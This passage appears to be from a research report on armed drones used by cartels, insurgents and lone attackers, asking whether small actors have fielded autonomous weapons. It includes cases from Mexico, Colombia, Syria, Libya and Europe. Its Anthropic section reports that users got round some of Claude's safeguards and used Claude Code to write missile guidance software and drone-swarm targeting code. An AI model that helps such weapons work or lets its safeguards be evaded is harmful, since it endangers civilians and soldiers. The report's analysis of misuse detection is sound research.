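In July 2025 the French outlet Intelligence Online reported that Ukraine was investigating Latin American volunteers in its International Legion. Mexico's intelligence agency had reportedly warned that some had enlisted to learn to fly FPV drones for criminal groups. Defense News' *Drug cartel operatives snuck into Ukraine for drone training* (2025) relays the most detailed case, a Mexican with the alias "Águila-7". He allegedly joined in March 2024 on false Salvadoran papers, completed drone training in Lviv and made his instructors suspicious because he already knew so much. At least three former fighters from the FARC, the Colombian guerrilla movement that made peace in 2016, reportedly also passed through the legion.

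Almost all of this goes back to Intelligence Online. Altman could not verify its reporting and had asked the Ukrainian and Mexican agencies for comment. Neither Altman nor Defense News mentions an arrest or a charge. Ginn and Goodwin cite October 2025 reports that a cartel had sent a member to Ukraine, and conclude that the risk is already a reality. That seems too confident. An investigation is plausible and reasonably well reported, but public evidence does not establish that any cartel received a trained pilot from Ukraine.

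FPV drones appeared in Mexico about a year after Águila-7 allegedly enlisted, which fits the story. But cartels could also have learned from a distance. GNET's *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (2026) describes combat footage and technical advice from Ukraine circulating widely online, and treats direct training as only a possibility.

If the reports are true, the volunteers would have returned knowing how to fly and build FPV drones, cope with jamming and coordinate with other fighters, because the Ukrainian courses teach these skills. No volunteer is reported to have brought back target-recognition software. A cartel that sent members to war for this training must have been short of good pilots, and it would have responded by training more of them.

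### Colombia's rapid rise

Armed drones have spread well beyond Mexico. ACLED recorded about 670 armed-drone events in Latin America from 2018 to August 2026, more than 72 percent of them since the start of 2025 (Amaya, *Drones are becoming organized crime’s weapon of choice in Latin America*, 2026). Footage from a police raid in Rio de Janeiro in October 2025 showed a bomb falling towards the security forces. Colombia now has the most attacks in the region, according to ACLED figures in The Wall Street Journal's *The Deadly Drone War Terrorizing Colombia* (2026).

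The main drone users in Colombia are the ELN, a guerrilla army, and factions that rejected the FARC's peace deal. UNMAS's *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026), a paper by the UN's mine action service, dates the country's first armed drones to 2019, when the military stopped two near the Pacific coast. Attacks became frequent only in 2024, which UNMAS links to the suspension of a ceasefire that March. Dissident factions had recruited the FARC's former explosives experts, so they had more to learn about flying drones than about making bombs.

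Counts of drone attacks in Colombia differ widely. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) reports both ACLED's figures and the defence ministry's.

| Source of the count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | 1 | 38 | 149 |
| Defence ministry | 0 | 61 | 333 |

According to UNMAS, the ministry's 61 and 333 are "effective" attacks on the security forces. ACLED also counts attacks on civilians and rival groups, so its total should be higher if both had the same information, but they almost certainly do not. Army and police units report attacks on themselves in remote areas that journalists seldom reach, while ACLED relies heavily on public reporting. ACLED's rules for merging strikes, which also lower its count for Myanmar, probably widen the difference. Some caution about the 333 figure is also sensible, because the minister gave it while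 defending an emergency economic decree in the Senate.

Other totals use other definitions. UNMAS gives 119 officially reported incidents for 2024, and Latin America Reports' *Drone attacks increasingly affect civilians in Colombia's conflict* cites a ministry figure of 115. Both probably include attacks that the ministry did not class as effective. According to Colombia One's *Colombia Returns to Global Terrorism Index Top 10 As Violence Surges*, the Global Terrorism Index has only 77 for 2024 and 2025 together, perhaps because its definition excludes ordinary warfare. ACLED's count almost quadrupled in a year and the ministry's more than quintupled, so attacks clearly rose steeply.

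It is harder to tell whether this continued in 2026. *Attacks with Uncrewed Aircraft Systems (UAS) Carrying Explosive Devices in Colombia* (2026), a UN update, lists 121 incidents from January to May, with 21 people killed and 145 wounded. Its headline increase of 146 percent is the rise from 13 attacks in January to 32 in May. At the average pace of those five months, the year would end with about 290 attacks, nearly twice ACLED's figure for 2025 but fewer than the ministry's.

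The same update lists three cases involving fibre-optic drones and two "swarm" attacks. In one swarm attack, at least 15 drones flew at the same time and wounded two soldiers. The update uses "swarm" to mean interconnected drones under a single command centre, so human pilots may have flown them, as at Gao.

### What the drones are for

Cartels in Mexico most often aim armed drones at civilians, community defence forces and rivals, according to NCITE's data. Attacks on police and soldiers are less common but seem to be increasing. Haugstvedt separately studied 44 incidents between 2017 and 2024 and found that cartels hit civilians and private property far more often than most armed groups do, according to Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (2026). Haugstvedt thinks cartels choose these targets deliberately. Bombing a farming village warns its people against supporting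 a rival, and a film of the attack spreads the warning to more people.

The Jalisco cartel has used drone bombing to drive people off land. Its rivals in Michoacán had strong ties to local communities, and Brookings reports that the cartel bombed rural areas so heavily that tens of thousands of people left. La Nueva Familia Michoacana carried out 15 of its 20 recorded attacks of 2024 within 72 hours that March. In late November 2026, drones dropped explosives around homes in the mountains of Guerrero while a Catholic priest was visiting. The priest had been supporting a community since the same cartel kidnapped eight of its members in September, according to *Drone-bombing the biosphere* (Deslandes, 2026).

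Colombian groups target the state more often. The army and police were the targets in 72 of the 121 incidents in the UN update. UNMAS thinks the groups want to control corridors for drug trafficking and illegal mining rather than defeat the security forces outright. Drones can help with this even when they miss. CSIS's *Illicit Innovation* predicts that army units will be unwilling to move without protection once they know a group has armed drones.

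### Why have these groups kept human pilots?

No published study, government assessment or press investigation appears to document a Latin American cartel or armed group attacking with a drone that chose its own target or used terminal guidance. UNMAS calls the armed drones in Colombia "mainly remote operated" and mentions autonomy only as a future concern. The NCITE researchers likewise said AI-enabled autonomy will help cartels later. Many attacks have no known attacker, so an isolated exception could have escaped notice.

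Ziemer wrote in September 2025 that drones able to carry out a mission without a pilot were beyond these groups' abilities. Brookings puts more emphasis on need, arguing that precise targeting is hard for criminal groups but also unnecessary. Both explanations could be true, but they lead to different forecasts. Better AI tools could fairly soon make up for a lack of ability, but they would change less if these groups have little use for autonomy.

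Brookings' explanation seems the better one for most of the attacks in Mexico. A village is large and does not move, and a cartel that wants its residents to leave doesn't need to hit a particular house. The pilot can usually stay a few kilometres away, often in territory the cartel controls. Labour is also cheap: Damiani puts the average pay of a border lookout at about 100 dollars a month, and although a skilled pilot surely costs more, a large cartel can afford several. But killing a particular person takes detailed reconnaissance and either a skilled pilot or AI-enabled targeting. Ginn and Goodwin note that gangs therefore still employ hitmen.

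Jamming would give these groups a stronger reason to want terminal guidance, as it did in Myanmar. Ziemer thought Latin American armies had little capacity to jam drones, so he doubted that fibre-optic drones would become important in the region, where he had seen no sign of them. Within a month Ginn and Goodwin reported that Mexican criminals had them, and by May 2026 they had appeared in Colombia. Some cartel gunmen now carry jammers, and Colombia is planning to spend about 1.7 billion dollars on defences against drones. The documented response to jamming so far is fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control and is simpler than autonomous guidance software.

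Smuggling gives these groups a more obvious financial reason to operate without crews. Ginn and Goodwin mention autonomous underwater vehicles designed to carry drugs in bulk, although navigating to a delivery point does not require recognising a target. The first uncrewed "narco-submarine" that the Colombian navy seized, in July 2025, was designed to be piloted remotely over a satellite link.

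## What weapons do lone attackers and small cells use?

Lone attackers and small cells outside war zones use knives, vehicles, guns, fire and home-made bombs. They have rarely attacked with a drone of any kind, piloted or not.

The *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), an annual review by the EU's police agency, Europol, counts 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025, including 20 that the authorities foiled and three that failed. The total includes 15 stabbings, 11 bombings, seven arson attacks, five shootings, two cases of property damage and one car driven into a crowd. Europol reports no drone attack, but it gives no method for the other four, so a drone plot could be among them. Lone attackers carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks, nine with a blade and one each with a gun, a car and an incendiary device.

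Weapons vary with the type of attacker. eucrim's *Europol TE-SAT 2025* reports that arson was the most common method in 2024, used in 22 of 58 attacks, largely because left-wing and anarchist groups were more active that year. A confidential EU assessment described in RFE/RL's *Leaked EU Report Warns Of Rising Terror Risk* found that Islamist attacks and plots still mostly involved blades, blunt objects, guns and improvised explosives.

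Simple methods also seem to succeed more often. Europol's breakdowns by ideology imply that attackers completed nine of the 15 stabbings in 2025 but only three of the 11 bombings, and those three killed nobody. Making a bomb requires purchases, research and often advice, all of which give the police time to notice. The real difference is uncertain, because the statistics will rarely include people who consider a stabbing and give up. Simple weapons can also do great harm. The man who drove into a crowd in Munich in February 2025 killed two people and injured 57, about 70 percent of the people jihadists injured in the EU that year.

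Some attackers use new technology but still choose an old weapon. The man who drove a truck into a New Orleans crowd on New Year's Day 2025 had scouted the area with smart glasses and rented the electric truck through a peer-to-peer service, according to Broekaert and Clarke.

Even cells with suspected state backing have stayed with familiar methods. In September 2026 British police detained a group of men after three suspicious vans were seen heading for RAF Fairford, an air base where American bombers were stationed. *US charges 3 men with plotting terror attacks* (Sisak, Neumeister and Tucker, 2026) reports that American prosecutors have charged three men over an alleged Iranian-backed plan to bomb the base. Iran denies involvement. If the charges are accurate, a sponsor that has plenty of drones and has given drone technology to Hezbollah still relied on vans, perhaps because they are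 much easier to obtain in England.

### Drone plots and how they ended

The best-documented drone plot by an individual targeted the power grid in Nashville, Tennessee. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Arrested and Charged with Attempting to Use a Weapon*, Skyler Philippi, a white supremacist, told an FBI informant in June 2024 that he wanted to carry out a mass shooting at a YMCA. By July he was talking about electrical substations. He studied earlier attacks on substations, concluded that guns would not do enough damage, and decided to use a drone carrying explosives. In September he scouted a substation with undercover FBI staff and ordered explosives from them. Agents arrested him near the site in November, with the drone switched on and the bomb beside it.

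Philippi was able to build and test-fly the drone alone, but he turned to other people for explosives and lookouts. Those people worked for the FBI, and the bombs its informants supplied were inert, Nashville Scene reported. He pleaded guilty in September 2025, according to ABC News' *Man pleads guilty to neo-Nazi-inspired plot to bomb Nashville energy facility* (2025).

An earlier American case was similar. Rezwan Ferdaus planned to fly model aircraft packed with explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol. Undercover agents provided the explosives, and a federal court sentenced him to 17 years in 2012. In Britain, Mohamad Al-Bared, an engineering doctoral student, built a drone at home for Islamic State. Police found it before he could pass it on, and a court gave him a life sentence in 2023.

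The case closest to a success arose from a personal feud. American prosecutors said that a Pennsylvania man used a drone in 2019 to drop homemade explosives near a former girlfriend's home. A court later sentenced him to five years in prison for offenses involving illegal weapons and an unregistered drone.

Belgian police stopped a plot in Antwerp at a much earlier stage. In October 2025 they arrested three young people suspected of planning to attack politicians, including the prime minister, Bart De Wever. The federal prosecutor said there were indications that the suspects "aimed to construct" a drone able to carry a payload (Rose, 2025), which suggests that they did not yet have one. Two men are due to go on trial on December 8, 2026, according to Aktualności.BE's *Proces młodych dżihadystów w Antwerpii* (2026).

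De Wever had been a target before. The Brussels Times' *Terrorist assassination plot against Belgian PM foiled* describes a young man who was looking for a Kalashnikov, handguns and explosives in 2023. Police had watched the suspects for months after a warning from the security service. Choosing a drone instead of guns made little difference to the result, because police reached both sets of plotters while they were still trying to equip themselves.

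Most of these plotters had chosen targets that are hard to approach on foot, such as a fenced substation, the Pentagon or a head of government. A drone can help reach such targets, but someone who wants to attack strangers in a street doesn't need that help. No published account of these cases mentions target-recognition software, which would have added little against a building or a substation, since neither moves.

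Some attackers who own drones don't use them as weapons. Thomas Crooks shot at Donald Trump with a rifle at a Pennsylvania rally in July 2024. About two hours earlier, he had flown a drone near the site, according to the FBI director's testimony to Congress.

### How attackers have used AI

Attackers have mostly used chatbots to look things up. Europol reports that extremists have used AI applications for preliminary research before attacks, and the individual cases fit that description.

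In April 2025, authorities in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser on suspicion of planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. Broekaert and Clarke report that investigators found no imminent plot, only ChatGPT logs full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives.

India's National Investigation Agency filed a charge sheet in May 2026 over the Delhi bombing of November 2025. It reportedly says that one of the main accused, who had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. The agency had earlier accused a member of the cell of modifying drones. The attack itself was a car bombing near the city's Red Fort. If the accusations are right, the cell used this old method even though it had some help from AI and at least one person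 working on drones.

According to Las Vegas police, a serving US soldier asked ChatGPT about explosives before blowing up a rented truck outside a hotel in the city on January 1, 2025. OpenAI had flagged chat logs from the attacker in the 2026 school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but Broekaert and Clarke write that the company did not act on them appropriately.

Chatbots may have made some of these people better informed or more determined, but there is no sign that AI led any of them to a new kind of weapon. On an Islamic State forum, Broekaert and Clarke saw supporters suggest that a chatbot could write code for an attack drone, but the supporters shared only the idea. The two analysts warn that few AI-assisted plots are known partly because investigators publish so little. That is a good reason to think chatbot use is more common than the record shows, but a weaker reason to suspect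 hidden autonomous attacks, because a drone strike in a Western city would be much harder to overlook than a chat log.

### Why individuals face harder limits

The attack at Gao in Mali required dozens of people, whereas a lone attacker has to do all the buying, building, bomb-making, scouting and flying. Few people are good at all of these, and a weakness in any one can ruin the plan. Europol found that jihadists in the EU still discussed complex methods in 2025 but lacked the experience or contacts to use them. According to CSIS, many attacks by untrained people fail because of stress, poor preparation or simple logistical mistakes.

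Testing is also difficult for anyone without territory. Philippi could fly a drone near a Tennessee town without much trouble, but detonating a trial bomb there would be much harder. An individual paying from savings may also afford only one or two aircraft.

Many individuals also spend little time preparing. The man who stabbed people outside a bar in Bielefeld, Germany, on May 18, 2025, decided to kill only at the start of that month. He had joined Islamic State in Syria about ten years earlier, so he probably had more relevant experience than most lone attackers, but he still used knives. Others are very young. Of the 486 people arrested for terrorist offences in the EU in 2025, at least 130 were 18 or younger.

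Some lone attackers may have little use for the main benefit of a remote weapon, which is that the user can stay away from the target and survive. Someone who stabs strangers in public or drives into a crowd will probably die or be caught on the spot, as the Munich driver was, and most such attackers presumably know this. Some jihadists regard dying in an attack as martyrdom. Distance matters little to them, and from a distance they could react less easily if something went wrong.

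Attackers who do want to escape often have easier ways to do so than using an autonomous weapon, such as setting a fire at night. Left-wing and anarchist attackers in Italy and Greece set fires and planted bombs in 2025, and Europol attributes most of their attacks to unknown perpetrators.

A drone makes most sense for an attacker who has a guarded target and wants to escape. Philippi fits this description, since he talked about wearing disguises and burning his clothes afterwards. But a person can pilot a drone into a substation from a safe distance, so even he had little need for autonomy. This is an inference from how attacks unfold, and motives vary. A minority of attackers may value distance a great deal, and they would be the ones to watch.

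### Could AI supply the missing team?

If individuals are held back because they work alone, AI might remove much of the disadvantage. Islamic State used to rely on "virtual planners", operatives abroad who coached attackers online. Broekaert and Clarke think chatbots may increasingly take over this role. An AI system can also do some of the work of a researcher, translator or programmer. CSIS agrees that AI may let small actors take on tasks that once required a larger organisation.

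The argument is strongest on secrecy. In *The Terrorists' Dilemma*, the political scientist Jacob Shapiro described how members of all such groups have to communicate to plan well, but expose themselves by doing so. Philippi came to the FBI's attention because he talked to people. If he had asked a machine instead, no informant would have heard his questions.

But using a chatbot or search engine also leaves records. The Vienna suspect's chat logs became evidence against him, and Europol describes two young men in Belgium who were detected in September 2025 because of their internet searches about explosives. These records help only if someone reads them and acts, which did not happen before Tumbler Ridge. Broekaert and Clarke are particularly concerned about AI models that people run on their own computers, because no company sees the conversation.

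A chatbot helps much less with the physical parts of an attack, since it can't supply explosives, keep watch or provide a safe place for trials. CSIS expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent but not to cause a dramatic rise in sophisticated attacks, because AI does not replace trust, money or experience.

This forecast fits the cases known so far, but in all of them AI served as an adviser. AI that steers a drone would replace the pilot, which could matter more to an individual than to a group that can train more pilots. The individual would still have to find explosives, and in both the Nashville and the Pentagon plots the plotter turned to undercover agents for help with that step.

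## Which cases come closest to a small actor with an autonomous weapon?

The closest known case is a small team of Russian freelancers who, in mid-2026, were writing software for drones that could pick out people and attack them without a human decision. No public account describes those drones flying or attacking anyone. People have described six other cases as autonomous weapons in small actors' hands or as steps in that direction. The table shows which of the four levels of control the evidence best supports for each case.

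| Case | Level of control | Who was behind it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Russian bases in Syria, 2018 | Pre-programmed | Unidentified militants | Fair |
| Houthi one-way drones, since 2016 | Pre-programmed against fixed targets; unclear against ships | The Houthis, with Iranian help | Good for an early model, thin for long-range ones |
| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | Disputed | Forces of the UN-backed government, with Turkish support | Contradictory |
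| JNIM's suspected use of AI | Remotely piloted | JNIM | Conjecture |
| Self-driving car bombs | Would be pre-programmed | Nobody on record | None |
| Guided weapons cell in Yemen, 2026 | Terminal guidance, in development | A cell in the north of the country | Good, but from one company |
| Drone swarm project in Russia, 2026 | Onboard target selection, in development | Freelancers claiming state funding | Good, but from one company |

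### The 2018 attack on Russian bases in Syria

On the night of January 5, 2018, 13 home-made drones attacked two Russian sites in Syria, ten at the Khmeimim air base and three at the Tartus naval facility. Russell compared this attack to cruise missiles. Russia's defence ministry reported that its missiles shot down seven drones and its electronic warfare units stopped the other six, with no casualties or damage, according to *#PutinAtWar*, an analysis by DFRLab, which checks official claims against public evidence.

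Six days later Major General Alexander Novikov showed reporters maps of flight routes that the ministry said it had taken from captured drones. According to the transcript in RNT Foundation's *Russia "Missiles & EW Defeated Drone Swarm Attack"* (2019), he said the drones had been programmed in advance to fly and release their bombs automatically. One also carried a camera for correcting the attack.

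Novikov used these details to argue that the militants must have had help from a technologically advanced country. DFRLab found no concrete evidence for that in the briefing, and pointed out that a rebel arms market on social media was already selling home-made drones. But Russia was not alone in saying the drones were pre-programmed. A former British Army officer also inferred it from their lack of cameras, in an article summarised by Slashdot's *Russian Military Base Attacked By Drones*.

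That October, DW's *Russia says US helped drones target Russians* (2018) quoted Alexander Fomin, a Russian deputy defence minister, as saying that an American reconnaissance plane took manual control of the drones when they met Russian jamming. This is hard to reconcile with Novikov's account. Neither account describes a drone recognising a target, and if Fomin's were true, the drones would be further from autonomy because a person would have steered them at the end.

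The attack shows that militants could launch more than a dozen drones from one place without a pilot for each, eight years before the Gao attack needed 18 pilots. They could pre-program the drones because an air base doesn't move. But if Russia really stopped six drones with electronic warfare, pre-programming seems to have given them little protection against it. Software that recognised the base from the air would have helped with this, so these militants had some reason to want it.

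### Houthi one-way drones

ACLED's *Six Houthi drone warfare strategies* lists 470 recorded events involving Houthi one-way drones up to its publication in August 2024. The best physical evidence comes from the start of that campaign. In *Iranian Technology Transfers to Yemen* (2017), Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons found in war zones, documents seven drones held by Emirati forces, six of them reportedly intercepted in Yemen's Marib province. Houthi and allied forces had flown drones of this kind into the Saudi-led coalition's air defences.

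Emirati officials said that the drones crashed into the radars of Patriot missile batteries. The rebels had programmed the drones with satellite guidance, using publicly available data, according to Israel Defense's *Iran Provides Suicide Drones to Houthi Rebels in Yemen*, so a person had chosen each radar before launch. Examining the drones established this, whereas video of the attacks would probably not have distinguished them from a radar-hunting weapon like the Israeli Harpy.

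Those were early, short-range drones. The Houthis have since fired drones and missiles at targets up to 2,600 kilometres away and now make many of their weapons inside Yemen from smuggled parts, according to XCEPT, a research programme on cross-border conflicts. It is unclear how their drones reach moving ships. A drone that could sense a ship and steer to it would be an exception to the claim only if a Houthi workshop, rather than Iran, had built or fitted the guidance. That would be hard to establish for a weapon assembled locally from foreign parts. The Houthis are the group most likely to produce such an exception.

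### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. A person can fly it, or it can steer itself using machine vision. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on its use in Libya the previous year, during an offensive by the UN-backed Government of National Accord in Tripoli against troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová for the Red Cross, quotes the panel's report. The panel wrote that the Kargu-2 and similar weapons "hunted down" retreating troops and supply convoys, and that their users had programmed them to attack with no data link to an operator.

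The panel did not specify whether any attack took place with the link cut, and Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that it did not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone. Headlines around the world nevertheless announced the first killing by an autonomous robot. Two specialists who spoke to The Verge interpreted the passage differently. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought it "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, accepted that the drone could be used that way but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that missiles and howitzers were firing in the same battle, so it is hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

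Turkish officials deny that the Kargu-2 was used autonomously. *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (Al-Monitor, 2021) cites military sources who confirmed that the drone had flown in Libya several times, but said that nobody had allowed it to select its own targets. According to EurAsian Times, the chief executive of STM, the state-owned manufacturer, said that an operator has to press a button. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, acknowledged that autonomous attack was technically possible, but said that humans controlled even the drone's navigation to the target.

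All of these people had reason to deny it, since sending the drones to Libya broke a UN arms embargo. STM had also advertised the drone's ability to use machine learning against vehicles and people, a claim that helps sales. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, treats such marketing as no more credible than the denials. According to the commentary, the drone was autonomous by most definitions if it could tell many kinds of target apart and run the whole attack. If it only locked on to something in its video picture and followed it, it was closer to a heat-seeking missile, which would make this a case of terminal guidance. The commentary concludes that it is impossible to say which of these the drone could do.

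Whether the Kargu-2 attacked people autonomously matters less for small actors than the headlines suggested. A state-owned company built it, Turkey supported its use, and the forces using it fought for a recognised government, even if that government relied heavily on militias. Even if this was the first autonomous attack on people, it would not show that a militia had made such a weapon. UNIDIR also predicted that the first adopters would be actors willing to try highly imperfect weapons rather than rich, cautious states. So far the main reports have come from Russia and Ukraine, so UNIDIR was right that rich, cautious states would not be first, but the actors that took the risk were still states.

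### JNIM's suspected use of AI

*Countering JNIM's Drone Proliferation in the Sahel* (Milnes and Lyammouri, 2025) suggests that JNIM uses AI for its drones. It first says that open-source AI tools "may be supporting" the group's progress, since people in other conflicts have used models that run offline to help modify drones, plan flights and fix faults. The conclusion is less cautious and lists JNIM's use of offline AI among the developments that "appear to be reinforcing" its drone campaign. The paper cites no direct evidence of this use, such as a seized computer, a defector's account or an intercepted conversation.

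Other explanations fit the same facts. JNIM had absorbed fighters from the more skilled FLA, and Milnes and Lyammouri think repeated trial and error also contributed. The group stopped showing new capabilities around the time the paper came out, which would be surprising if a new tool were speeding up its progress. Offline AI leaves few traces, so the suggestion that it helped could still be right. Even then, AI would have advised the people who modified the drones, and pilots would still have flown them. Milnes and Lyammouri mention greater onboard autonomy only as a later possibility.

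### Self-driving car bombs

Analysts have worried since at least the mid-2010s about self-driving car bombs, which would let a group attack without a driver dying. No attack of this kind appears to have been publicly confirmed up to December 2026, although nobody seems to keep a systematic count. A car that drove itself to an address would need a lot of AI to recognise traffic, but it would still be a pre-programmed weapon because a person would have chosen the target before it set off.

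Islamic State, probably the most experienced user of car bombs, improved its vehicles but kept using human drivers. Broekaert and Clarke describe it experimenting with scooters, tanks, armoured personnel carriers and bulldozers in Iraq and Syria, and making its bombs more lethal through trial and error. Towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, the quality of the bombs fell, mainly because so many of the group's skilled engineers had died. The group was running out of engineers sooner than willing drivers, so self-driving vehicles would have saved drivers but required more work from its engineers, who were scarcer.

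### The weapons cell in Yemen

The last two cases come from Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers six cases of conventional weapons work, a kind of misuse that Anthropic had not reported before, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Four involved users in China and Russia whom Anthropic tied to state or defence-industry work. The other two involved smaller, more loosely connected groups, and in both the users got round some of the company's safeguards.

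The first was a cell in northern Yemen with three programmes. One was for a guided rocket designed to home in on its target in the final phase of flight. Another was for a ballistic missile with a stated range goal above 2,000 kilometres. The third was for a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound.

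The cell used Claude Code, a version of the model that writes and runs software, in place of human software engineers. Its members ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The cell produced software to estimate a vehicle's position, steer it and keep it stable, along with simulations of its flight.

The cell then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours its members returned to ask Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. It banned their accounts, but by then they had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude, so the ban may have slowed the work without ending it.

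A single failure is weak evidence about what the cell could eventually do, since states' early rocket tests often fail too, and the fault may have had nothing to do with the software. The cell already had a weapons effort under way, and AI filled one gap in it. Anthropic judged that the people in its weapons cases already knew the hardware they were writing code for and had access to it.

Anthropic locates the cell in northern Yemen, most of which the Houthis control. The location suggests Houthi consent, since it is hard to imagine anyone there working on a 2,000-kilometre missile without it. If so, the cell belonged to or worked beside one of the best-equipped armed groups in the world, which has had years of Iranian help. Even then, a working version of the cell's homing rocket, built locally and used in an attack, would count as a small actor's semi-autonomous weapon.

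### The drone swarm project in Russia

The Russian team was aiming for full autonomy. In mid-May 2026 it began building software for a swarm of FPV drones in the strict sense, meaning that the drones would share information and keep working together when some were lost. Software on each drone would decide whether to attack, observe or return, and would steer the drone to its target by camera. It could choose targets, with "person" as one of the categories, and give the order to detonate with no human involved. The team also trained software to distinguish "enemy" from "friendly" equipment, and planned its missions around Ukrainian front-line cities.

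The team tested its code in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards, but Anthropic describes no flight test or use in the field. These tests leave out most of what makes it difficult to recognise a person from a moving drone, such as smoke, trees, bad light and people trying to hide. Anthropic's published cases end in August, so the team got this far in about three and a half months at most, using models weaker than the company's strongest.

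Anthropic thinks the team was probably a few freelancers who took both civilian and military jobs, not a state body. Eight of the nine accounts it linked to them had done only ordinary freelance work. The team had ties to a regional university with a federal research centre. They also claimed funding from Russia's defence ministry and two state technology programmes, which Anthropic could not verify. If the claims are true, the team was a small defence contractor; otherwise it was a group of private individuals who chose to apply their work to their own government's war. Either way, they could expect the authorities where they lived to tolerate them, which no cell in Europe or the United States could.

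Both accounts depend on Anthropic, which saw what users typed to its own model but acknowledges that its view of the wider Yemeni programme was limited. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its monitoring works. Still, the details are specific, and most of them count against the idea that AI simply enables a novice to build an autonomous weapon.

### How would an investigator know?

Someone watching an attack has little evidence of whether the weapon is acting autonomously. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge. Witnesses often cannot answer much simpler questions. Lyammouri and Milnes did not classify two JNIM strikes in Burkina Faso in March 2025 as one-way attacks, because the reports did not make clear whether the drones had flown into their targets or dropped something on them.

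Video that the attackers publish is a little more useful. If the drone's camera feed continues until impact, the link to the pilot was working, so a person could have been steering. A feed that cuts out earlier is ambiguous, because an ordinary radio link often fails when a drone drops behind a hill or a building.

How a drone responds to jamming is another clue to whether it guides itself. On April 7, 2026, the FLA sent two FPV drones at a Malian army position near Aguelhok, and both got through although the defenders reportedly had jammers. Lyammouri and Milnes suggest fibre-optic control or some other way of avoiding the jamming. Fibre-optic control is more likely because the FLA has had it since July 2025, but terminal guidance or a weak jammer would also explain the result.

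One of the two drones at Aguelhok did not explode. An intact drone is the best evidence for an investigator, because it may still contain the remains of a cable, a record of its route or recognition software. But UNIDIR warns that even taking a weapon apart does not always show what it can do. Many ordinary camera drones can also follow a person or car while filming, so any tracking software could have been there before the drone was armed.

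Patterns across many attacks could be better evidence of autonomy than any single wreck. The Gao attack involved 18 pilots for 25 drones, which fits human control. The same launch with three pilots would be difficult to explain without autonomy, at least if the targets could move. Repeated strikes on decoys or burnt-out vehicles that a pilot would have ignored would also be suspicious.

Anthropic notes that governments, UN panels and outside investigators have historically uncovered weapons work like this from recovered hardware and public sources. An AI company can find a project in its records much earlier, while the code is still in simulation, unless the project's members use only locally run models.

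A few dozen isolated autonomous attacks could well be hidden in the record, but routine use by one group would be much harder to miss. If investigators examine 100 drones picked at random and find no onboard targeting, up to roughly 3 percent of all drones could still have it, at the usual 95 percent confidence. After only seven drones, the number that Conflict Armament Research had in Yemen, the share could be as high as 35 percent. Three percent of the roughly 2,100 strike events that ACLED counted in Myanmar would be about 60 attacks. No public tally exists of how many recovered drones experts have examined for onboard targeting, and the drones that survive to be examined are not a random sample. If one in ten of a group's drones had onboard targeting, examining 30 of them would turn up at least one about 96 percent of the time.

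## What does research on terrorist innovation say about which weapons get adopted?

Researchers broadly agree that small actors mostly take up weapons that are already cheap, simple and common, and that they tend to adapt tools rather than invent them. *Terrorist Innovation Model and Drone Adoption Explained* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises a recent version of this view, in which terrorist innovation relies on adaptation, emulation and small improvements. Researchers disagree about why some tools spread and others don't. Some stress the properties of the weapon, while others stress the group's organisation, its practical know-how or the pressure it is under. These explanations lead to different forecasts for autonomous weapons.

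### Dynamite, the Kalashnikov and the consumer drone

In *Power to the People* (2020), the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin set out a theory of "lethal empowerment" that tries to identify which new technologies are likely to become popular tools of political violence. According to Broekaert and Clarke, these technologies are typically easy to get, fairly cheap, portable, concealable, simple to use and sold off the shelf, and they belong to a cluster of new technologies that reinforce one another. A review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* adds that the technology is no longer at the cutting edge.

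Cronin (2020), in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, distinguishes closed technological revolutions from open ones by who controls innovation. In a closed revolution, governments and scientific elites restrict access to expensive, complicated technology such as nuclear weapons. In an open one, companies sell the technology to everyone, and hobbyists find uses that its inventors never planned. Cronin thinks the world has been in an open period since the 1990s, when the United States deliberately released technologies such as the internet for commercial development.

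Her main historical example is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867 for mining and construction. Ordinary people could buy it, and in Oregon it sold for 36 cents a pound. Governments hesitated to restrict a product that railways and mines needed, and competitors soon sold as many as 125 varieties. Armies had little use for it in artillery, so anarchists and nationalists were ahead of soldiers in using it for small bombs.

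The Soviet Union at first kept the Kalashnikov rifle even from its allies, then began supplying it abroad, and factories in China, Egypt, Poland and elsewhere produced it in huge numbers. Rebels won 34.9 percent of their wars between 1900 and 1949 and 55 percent after 1950, according to figures from Cronin's book that a reviewer of the book repeats in *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021). Cronin credits the rifle with only part of that rise.

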